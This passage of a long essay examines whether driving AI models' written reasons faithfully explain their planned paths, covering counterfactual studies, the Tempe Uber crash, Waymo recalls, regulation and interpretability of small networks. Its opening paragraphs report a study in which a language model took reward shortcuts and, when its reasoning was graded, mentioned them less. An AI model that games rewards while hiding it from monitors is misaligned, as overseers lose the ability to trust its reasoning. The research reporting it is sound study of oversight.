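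The second row shows that when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons read better but matched the driving less well. Google saw a related effect in a language model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned its reward without doing the task properly, and the share of these shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

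In a run where the grader could see the model's reasoning, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, such words stayed roughly constant, so grading the reasoning probably caused the fall. The experiment did not involve cars, but developers who grade a car's written reasons could likewise end up with text that scores well and reveals less about the driving.

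### Rewriting the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reason a model writes affects the path it plans. They tested Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its reason, then edited it and had the model plan again from the same pictures. Some edits changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless characters.

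Any new wording can disturb a network slightly, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

Δ = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path),

where D is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the edit's own effect is 0.6 metres. The table gives this effect in metres. Its last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. The figures for AutoVLA and ORION come from a different set of scenes from those for the Alpamayo models.

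| Model | Reason deleted | Meaningless text | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Changing the meaning of ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

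Meaning mattered more in Alpamayo-1.5, where rewriting the stated decision moved the planned path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. A fifth is not necessarily small, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change. The end of the path moved by about 2.1 metres, which is a lot if the edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" but little if it changed "keep going" to "stop". At ten metres a second, a car covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that the model plans, while one braking steadily at two metres per second squared stops after 25 metres, a difference of 39 metres.

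Deleting the stated reason moved Alpamayo-1.5's path only about five millimetres more than paraphrasing it did. The model can apparently plan its usual path without the reason, though a contradictory reason can change the path. In ordinary driving, the reason may therefore mostly repeat information that the action expert gets in other ways.

According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models have the same architecture, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. The agreement score of 0.85 therefore does not apply to the Alpamayo-R1 they tested. The text influenced the path more in Alpamayo-1.5, which suggests that training can strengthen this link.

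The researchers also compared the models' unedited reasons with their paths. When AutoVLA's reason included going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The figures were 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. However, this measure can count an Alpamayo path as a mismatch even when it follows the stated reason, because NVIDIA's labels define a nudge as a temporary shift. A car might nudge left around a lorry, return to its place in the lane, and end up further right because the road bends.

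AutoVLA's words predicted its path very well, yet changing its stated decision moved the path by only 0.2 metres on average. One would expect this if the words and the path came separately from the same input, perhaps the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. Someone who checked only whether the words and the driving agreed would have rated AutoVLA's explanations the best of the three.

### Withholding the picture or the car's speed

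In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) removed information from a model before training it. They took about 50,000 samples from recordings of real driving and had GPT-4.1 write reasons that fitted each human driver's path. They then trained versions of a seven-billion-weight model and scored their driving over three seconds.

| Model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
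|---|---|---|
| Pictures, recent motion and route, with a written reason | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same inputs, with no reason | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Recent motion and route only, with no reason | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Pictures only, with a written reason | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The version without visual input drove as well as the one that had it and wrote reasons. The researchers also replaced the decision in the first model's reason with an incompatible one from another scene. The model's scores barely changed, at 92.39 and 92.17. They conclude that the reasoning is an "ancillary byproduct" of training.

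That conclusion is well supported for these models on this test. But a model without pictures cannot detect a red light, and it does as well as the others, so the test cannot depend much on seeing. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a written reason would matter when the car has to respond to something ahead.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, placed stationary obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation. In 58.1 per cent of samples, the planned path ran into the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers, and the model's written reasons often mentioned it. In a closed-loop test of 24 scenes that required braking for a stopped vehicle, the car slowed down but still hit the vehicle in 13. A model can therefore describe a hazard correctly without responding to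 it adequately.

The researchers also removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's motion history changed its planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the car's stated reason with one from another clip had the smallest effect. Manalu and colleagues found a larger effect in the same model, perhaps because they chose replacement reasons that changed the decision, whereas a reason from another clip may happen to recommend the same action.

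In another test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, eight metres ahead of the car. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. However, most paths at that range already braked nearly to a stop, which left little room for a stronger response. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence.

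### What a stated reason can establish

At the empty junction, we can test whether the car's statement about a restricted view is true by editing the parked van out of the picture. We can also edit the statement to test whether its words helped cause the stop.

These tests can give different results. Suppose the van both helped cause the stop and led the model to write the sentence. The sentence would then be true, even if changing it had no effect on the stop. Now suppose the red reflection led the model to write about a restricted view, and that sentence slowed the car. The sentence would have influenced the driving but given the wrong cause. So finding that the text has only a weak effect on the car's path doesn't show that the stated reason is false.

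Manalu and colleagues came closer to testing the claims themselves. They edited the pictures to remove the objects that the models had named as reasons, including 157 for Alpamayo-1.5, and ran the models again. The new reasons no longer cited the missing objects, so what the models said depended on the pictures, but the paths did not always change when the reasons did. After the researchers removed a stopped lorry, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. The lorry was therefore not needed to produce that path, although something else in the scene might have produced it once the lorry was gone.

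A model that is good at answering questions about causes may not drive in a way that matches its answers. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects affected a car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths for the changed scenes. With so few models, this is weak evidence about any one of them, but it is a reason to test a model's answers and its driving together.

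A car's stated reason, like a driver's account of their own braking, is best treated as a hypothesis. It can save engineers work by suggesting which of the 60 objects in a scene to edit first. If the edit changes the car's path as the reason implies, the hypothesis gains support, at least for that scene. Otherwise, engineers can discard it and look for another.

When the reason a car states is false, a true explanation may still exist. The experiments on Alpamayo-1.5 suggest one, that its plans depend too much on the car's recent speed and too little on what is ahead. In 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance correlated at 0.645 with the car's speed and only 0.009 with the distance to an obstacle. The simulated obstacles are better evidence, because most of the recorded ones were vehicles parked at the kerb, which a good driver would also have passed without braking.

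Cercola and colleagues then added a penalty for driving past a safe stopping point and supplied the obstacle's exact position. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell from 13 to none, with no change to the model's weights. The model could already plan a safe stop, but the obstacle had too little influence on the plan. This explanation is partial but easy to understand, and the researchers found it by changing the model's inputs rather than trusting its written reasons.

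## How much explanation crash investigators, regulators and drivers need

Researchers needed only a partial explanation of Alpamayo-1.5 to stop it from hitting stationary vehicles in simulation. A crash investigator, a regulator and a passenger may each need to know something different, so the same software can be explained well enough for one of them but not for another.

### The death in Tempe

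On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, and its safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber's software was a modular pipeline, and the company gave investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a recording of what it had detected, predicted and planned. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline, which is shortened here.

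| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
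| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally had the goal of following that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded that object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's movement as she crossed the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

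The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only braking beyond its programmed limits could have prevented the collision. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies, during which the car did not brake and the safety driver got no alert. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could avoid the collision entirely. Braking that hard could not avoid it, so the car sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

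The lost history mattered because the car could just have stopped in time if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle. This is a rough calculation from the report's figures, and it ignores any delay in the brakes. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was nearly 50 metres away at the time of that first classification, and about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

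### Why the timeline was enough

The timeline doesn't explain why the software classified the same person as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. To find out, the investigators would have had to examine how the classifier worked. They didn't need that explanation because the most serious fault was in how the rest of the software handled a changing classification. Any classifier will sometimes change how it classifies an object, so a safe car has to be able to handle those changes.

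Uber could also see from the investigators' explanation what to change. The company altered the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake to soften unavoidable collisions. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo ran a similar check on the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the Volvo system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and both companies had an interest in the results.

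Even a complete explanation of the software would have left out some causes of the crash. The safety driver had spent 34 per cent of her time looking down towards her phone while the car was moving. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining operator was paying attention.

### The same crash with an end-to-end model

If an end-to-end model had been driving, investigators could still have recovered the car's speed, camera images and planned path at each moment. The other two columns of the timeline would have been empty unless the developers had also trained the network to list objects and predict their movements. Even then, as with Waymo's object list, the planned path might have depended on something those outputs left out.

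Investigators could recover part of the missing explanation by replaying the crash. With the exact weights and all the recorded inputs, they could find the first moment at which Herzberg's presence changed the planned path. They could then remove the bicycle from the recording, or add a crosswalk where she was walking, and run the model again. If the car braked early only when there was a crosswalk, they would have an explanation much like the NTSB's. They could also test whether the network's activity contained information about her that had too little effect on the path, as Alpamayo-1.5's activity did about the obstacles in front of it.

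Replaying scenes through the model would give engineers less assurance than Uber's code did. Because the rule that discarded an object's history was written in the code, engineers knew it applied to every object the car reclassified. Replays show only how the model behaves in the scenes someone thinks to test.

Nobody has yet published an investigation of this kind. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) lists only two completed cases as of April, Tempe and a 2017 crash involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas. Two Waymo cases were still open. In one, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles, causing minor injuries. The preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the car's speed as 17 mph and records that it braked, but doesn't include when its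 planner first responded to the child.

The closest thing to published findings on a heavily learned system is *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. It covers nine crashes of Teslas using FSD, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. A timeline like the one for the Tempe crash would have shown which of these two failures occurred in each case. NHTSA does not say which of the cars, if any, were running an end-to-end model.

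NHTSA has since asked for much of the information in such a timeline. In July 2026, it told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to supply the software version, logs, video and planned path for each crash. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears, and whether a later update would have improved the car's response. Tesla could answer these questions by replaying recordings, without working out what the network's weights mean.

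Secrecy can prevent outsiders from getting even this far. Popa (2026) writes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports on two crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes. Interpretability tools can't help outsiders recover those reasons.

### An explanation that did not cover every school bus

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that an explanation can be good enough for a repair and still leave a regulator uncertain. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly stopped for buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a function that moves the car when it is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. After a new release changed how the software predicted what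 other road users would do, it sometimes wrongly calculated that the stopped car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

This explanation involves two interacting causes and is easy to understand. Waymo's engineers found it in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. A human mistake had contributed to this incident, though to a bystander it looked like the earlier ones.

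In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's explanation may still be faithful for the incidents it was meant to cover, but it did not establish that the cars would stop reliably for school buses, which is what parents and regulators wanted to know.

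### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to record data and to show that their cars are safe. A company can do both without being able to explain why its network produced a particular path.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, monitor them on the road and store safety-related data (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on such evidence than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

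A companion UN text, the global technical regulation, includes duties about how the system drives. According to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but set no numerical performance targets and required no particular technology. On that wording, a manufacturer could use an end-to-end model that nobody can explain, as long as it could demonstrate safety in other ways.

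Recording rules limit what can be explained about a crash, because no future tool can analyse data that the car did not keep. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make cars store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That would have covered the whole period in which Uber's software detected Herzberg. But replaying a network that also uses lidar and radar requires those readings too, and perhaps older ones if the network carries information forward from earlier frames. CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise costs, but investigators may not know which data was essential until after a crash.

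The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires automated vehicles to have event data recorders, and its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles add safety management requirements. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful and competent human driver as its benchmark and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. California requires autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

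US federal law comes closer to requiring an explanation. NHTSA can demand answers from a manufacturer during an investigation, as it did from Tesla, and its recall form has a field called "Description of the cause". Waymo left that field blank in its school bus filing but described the cause elsewhere on the form. In a 2026 filing about construction zones on freeways, Waymo wrote that its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The company restricted freeway driving until it could find the root causes.

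Regulators can also act on what a car did without waiting for an explanation of why it did it. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after three of the company's cars drove into closed construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

### Whether human drivers do any better

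Examiners license human drivers after watching them drive, even though drivers cannot describe what their neurons are doing. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) draw on evidence that human decision-making is opaque too. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. On this view, if society accepts a driver's imperfect reasons, it should accept equally good ones from a car.

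Psychologists have found some support for the claim about overestimation. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, who suggest that people want more explanation from algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

Drivers' accounts can also leave out the most important facts. In June 2026 a Tesla ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings that it was on, but that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The car's data showed how he used the pedal but not why, and nobody can replay a driver's decision with one condition changed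 to find out.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for a higher standard from algorithms than from people. One reason to agree is that people share concepts. When a driver says "the sun was in my eyes," a listener can infer that the driver would probably have missed a cyclist too, and would have driven normally on a cloudy day. An investigator can also ask the driver follow-up questions. Learning that a planner stopped for a red reflection supports far fewer predictions about its behavior elsewhere. A vision-language-action model can answer questions, but engineers have to test whether its answers match its driving.

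The other reason is that a company copies the same software into every car. Suppose a fault appears at one junction in 100,000. A person who crosses 50 junctions a day would encounter it about once every five and a half years, but a fleet of 3,000 cars that each cross 200 a day would encounter it six times a day. A company can also copy a repair to every car, as Waymo did with its school bus update in under two weeks. But someone has to find the fault first, so explaining one car's mistake is much more useful than explaining one driver's.

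Zerilli and colleagues' argument is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation, since no driver has ever supplied one. But it is a poor reason to settle for the kind of account a driver gives at the roadside. Engineers can replay a network's decision thousands of times with different inputs, so we can reasonably expect a fuller explanation from them.

### Which explanation would serve

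Some failures of learned planners already have explanations that meet the standard of the Tempe investigation, and replaying crashes could supply more. No large planner has been explained completely, and a complete explanation may be too long for anyone to understand. Many practical needs fall between these two standards and require a partial explanation that covers a whole class of decisions.

| Who asks | What they need to know | What would serve |
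|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why the car stopped here | A local explanation |
| Safety driver | When the car is likely to fail, early enough to take over | A partial explanation, such as a warning that the planner does not respond to cyclists |
| Crash investigator | What the software detected and planned, and what would have prevented the crash | A local explanation, and a partial one if the fault could recur |
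| Court or insurer | Whether the driver, the software or something else caused the harm | A local explanation, and sometimes just a record of who was in control |
| Engineer fixing a fault | Every condition that triggers the fault | A partial explanation, tested on new scenes |
| Regulator approving a car | How often it will cause harm, including in rare situations | Strong evidence about its driving, with partial explanations to show where to test |
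| Anyone who wants a guarantee for every possible scene | What the planner does on every input | A complete explanation, or a mathematical proof about the behaviour in question |

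## What evidence would decide the question

One faithful explanation that a person can follow would show that such explanations exist. However many searches fail, a different tool might still find one, so ruling them out would require a lower bound, meaning a proof that every explanation below a certain length must be wrong by at least a certain amount.

One successful explanation refutes only sweeping claims. When Pomerleau found that his network was following the grass, he disproved the idea that nobody can explain anything a steering network does. Yampolskiy claims that some decisions have no accurate and comprehensible explanation, and explaining other decisions, however many, would not refute him. If able teams with large budgets kept failing for decades, it would be reasonable to suspect that people could not find the explanations, though their failure wouldn't show whether the explanations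 existed.

### Small networks that people have decoded

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does this at five frequencies, which are different speeds of going round the circle, and then scores each possible answer c:

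score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, wₖ is one of the five frequencies and αₖ is its weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer can produce a cosine close to 1 at one frequency but not at all five, so the right answer gets the highest total.

This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the average loss (a measure of error) on the roughly 8,900 pairs of numbers not used in training fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. One wrong answer would have pushed the average above 7 × 10⁻⁵, so the network and the formula both got every pair right. The formula therefore fully explains the network's answers on those pairs, though not its exact scores.

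Multiplication looked much less tidy. Two studies in 2024 found that networks trained to multiply on such a clock used all the frequencies at once. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) traced the apparent mess to the order in which people had listed the numbers. On a seven-hour clock, starting from 1 and multiplying repeatedly by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If these numbers occupy places 0 to 5, two of them can be multiplied by adding their places. For example, 2 is in place 2 and 6 is in place 3, so their product is in place 5, which holds the number 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5.

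Nguyen trained a network to multiply on a 113-hour clock, then analysed it with the numbers in their usual order and again with them reordered. None of its 512 units responded mainly to a single frequency in the first analysis, but 496 did in the second. Multiplication networks were therefore explainable in 2024, even though attempts to explain them had failed. But Nguyen could draw on existing mathematics for turning multiplication into addition, and nobody has an equivalent theory of road junctions.

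Researchers have not fully explained some other tiny networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but did not fully understand it. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network had nearly 600 times as many weights as that one. In August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

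ARC's standard is strict. Its researchers want to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. They did this for a network with ten weights, calculating an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. People can know a good deal about a network without meeting that standard. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, by a reader of ARC's post, describes four of the 432-weight network's 16 units with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The passenger at the empty junction needs an explanation more like the reader's than like ARC's.

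### Five tests for a planner

The same kinds of test could be run on a driving model. The table sets out which results would favour which view.

| Test | Result favouring "not yet extractable" | Result favouring a more pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A short explanation lets people forecast the planner's choices, even in unusual scenes | Forecasts stay near a simple baseline, whoever writes the explanation |
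| Planted rule | A team finds a hidden rule without knowing what it is | Teams keep missing rules that are there, which suggests that explanations are out of reach |
| Replacement | A planner written from the explanation makes the same choices, including the mistakes | The copy matches only when it is nearly as complicated as the network |
| Trend | The unexplained part keeps shrinking as tools and computing grow | It levels off at about the same point for very different tools |
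| Lower bound | Someone finds a short description that is accurate on real roads | A proof that every short description is often badly wrong there, which would make a complete explanation impossible in principle |

### Forecasting the planner's choices

In a prediction test, people read the explanation and forecast what the planner will do in new scenes, which shows whether anyone can use the explanation. A program written from the explanation can also make forecasts, to check whether the explanation is accurate. The organisers have to limit the explanation's length in advance, because otherwise the file containing the planner's weights would score best.

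Tests of an explanation also need a baseline, because an explanation of the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built could do well just by restating two of the planner's inputs, the route instruction and the car's recent motion. The following invented numbers are counts of the stop-or-go decisions each method forecasts correctly in 1,000 new scenes. Fifty of the scenes contain something unusual, such as a reflection, that often makes this planner stop.

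| Forecast based on | All 1,000 scenes | 950 ordinary scenes | 50 unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and route only | 900 | 890 | 10 |
| The explanation | 960 | 945 | 15 |
| The full model, run again | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

A fair score is the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation removes:

(explanation − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The explanation scores 60 out of 100 overall, with 55 out of 60 (92 per cent) in ordinary scenes but only 5 out of 40 (12.5 per cent) in unusual ones. An engineer who saw only the overall score would overestimate the explanation, which is almost useless for the stops that puzzle passengers. A high score in unusual scenes would be strong evidence that understandable explanations of such stops exist, but a low score shows only that this explanation doesn't supply them.

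The online study by Kenny and colleagues mainly measured whether people gave up a mistaken belief. *OCTET* (2023) comes closer to a true prediction test. Its method edits a picture of a road until a network changes its decision, so that people can see what mattered. Twenty people studied pictures, the network's decisions and the edited versions, while another 20 saw only the pictures and decisions. Both groups then predicted the network's decisions on new pictures. The first group was right 70 per cent of the time and the second 52.5 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The first group therefore made 37 per cent fewer errors than the second.

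That is a real gain from a small study, but the network only classified whether the car could turn right. *ACTER* (2024) found no such benefit in a highway-driving task. Its participants watched crashes and read explanations of which earlier actions would have changed the outcome. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures any better than less practical explanations did, so the study doesn't show that explanations are worthless.

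### Hiding a rule and looking for it

In a planted-rule test, engineers would train a planner to follow a secret rule, such as stopping for red neon signs, and give it to a team that doesn't know the rule. They should also give the team planners with no planted rule, to see how often it reports one that isn't there. If the team misses a planted rule, the engineers will know that there was something to find. The test would measure whether people can find explanations, but it would provide little evidence about whether every decision has one.

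The OCTET study used a network deliberately trained with a flaw. A car on either side of the road could affect whether the network allowed a right turn, when only obstacles on the right should have mattered. Of the 20 people who saw edited pictures, 13 mentioned the left side when describing what they had learned, and none of the other 20 did. The researchers generously counted anyone who used the word "left", but seven people who saw the pictures still missed the flaw.

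*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) reported less encouraging results. It asked people to find biases planted in an image network. Neither of two explanation methods, one of which also used altered pictures, worked better than showing people the network's outputs for a grid of images. A well-arranged set of examples may be harder to beat than the baseline in the OCTET study.

Researchers can also test methods of explanation on a simulated system whose whole mechanism they know. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, did this with a simulated zebrafish larva. A search program driven by a language model wrote models that forecast the fish's neural activity much better than established methods did. But models could forecast well by exploiting statistical shortcuts, even when they were given information about what the fish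 sensed. An explanation of driving software could do well on the prediction test in the same way, unless the shortcuts fail in the new scenes.

A planted rule is probably easier to find than an accidental one, because the person who planted it could put it into words. A planner may have learned, by accident, a mixture of brightness, height and speed that nobody has named.

### Driving with the explanation instead of the planner

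The replacement test is more demanding. An engineer who has never seen the network writes a planner from the explanation alone, and then the new planner and the network each drive through the same simulated streets. The test should be closed-loop, meaning that each planner's actions affect the situations it faces next, so that small differences between the two can grow.

ARC's researchers have done something similar with their tiny networks. Using what they had learned, they built versions by hand.

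| Trained network | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
|---|---|---|
| 32 weights | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 weights | 95.3% | 99% |

The hand-built versions are more accurate, which is a weakness if they are meant to explain the originals. The 432-weight network is wrong on 4.7 per cent of lists and its hand-built counterpart on about 1 per cent, so the two must disagree on at least about 3.7 per cent. The counterpart also has 22 units, and the original has 16. Likewise, a hand-written planner that drove straight through the empty junction would drive better than the original but explain it less well. Engineers should therefore compare the two planners' choices scene by scene, as well as their driving scores.

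Even perfect agreement would not show which mechanism a network uses. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on the same clock addition task learn different algorithms, depending partly on the relative strength of their attention and linear layers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers the known variants. Whether two such networks have the same explanation therefore depends on how much detail the explanation includes.

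Some larger models can be reduced to much smaller ones. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) took DynaMix, a model that forecasts how physical and other systems change over time, and reduced it step by step to an interpretable form with two parameters. It would be surprising if a planner for city streets could be reduced that far. In driving, CW-Net replaces only the planner's last scoring layer.

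### Whether the unexplained part is shrinking

Optimists expect the unexplained part of a planner to shrink as researchers improve their tools and use more data and computing power. Tao and colleagues provide an early measurement for driving, having trained each of their methods once on 800 scenes and once on 68,538. The table gives averages for the three driving world models, including the scores on labelled scenes.

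| Method | Unexplained activity, 800 scenes | Unexplained activity, 68,538 scenes | Match with labels, 800 scenes | Match with labels, 68,538 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 40.7% | 32.0% | 0.539 | 0.540 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 42.6% | 33.2% | 0.571 | 0.567 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 54.6% | 36.2% | 0.504 | 0.537 |
| spatialBSF | 33.0% | 24.5% | 0.579 | 0.589 |

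With more data, every method reconstructed the activity more accurately. But the features matched human labels hardly any better, except those from the archetypal autoencoder, which started lowest. A trend in reconstruction alone could therefore mislead people about progress towards an explanation they can use. Tao and colleagues also warn that they have not confirmed that the two sets of reconstruction figures come from comparable test scenes.

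If the comparison is sound, using 86 times as many scenes cut spatialBSF's unexplained share by about a quarter. At that rate, reaching 1 per cent would take about eleven more 86-fold increases, which is more driving than anyone could record. Most of the reduction would have to come from better tools. On the larger dataset, switching from an ordinary autoencoder to spatialBSF also cut the unexplained share by about a quarter, though it could use four times as many numbers to describe each piece of activity.

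In other fields the trend depends on the kind of network. ARC has methods that estimate a simple network's average output from its weights more accurately than running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. These methods work for wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes sparse circuits, which have few connections to trace, but they come from new networks trained to be easier to read. A test of the trend in planners already on the road would have to keep the network fixed and change only the tools.

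If progress in explaining the software levelled off, pessimists would have better evidence than they have now, but that evidence could still mislead. If researchers had measured Nguyen's multiplication network in the wrong order, more computing would not have made it look any less disorderly. A plateau would be more convincing if several unrelated methods reached it and the part they all failed to explain clearly affected the driving.

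### Proofs for and against short explanations

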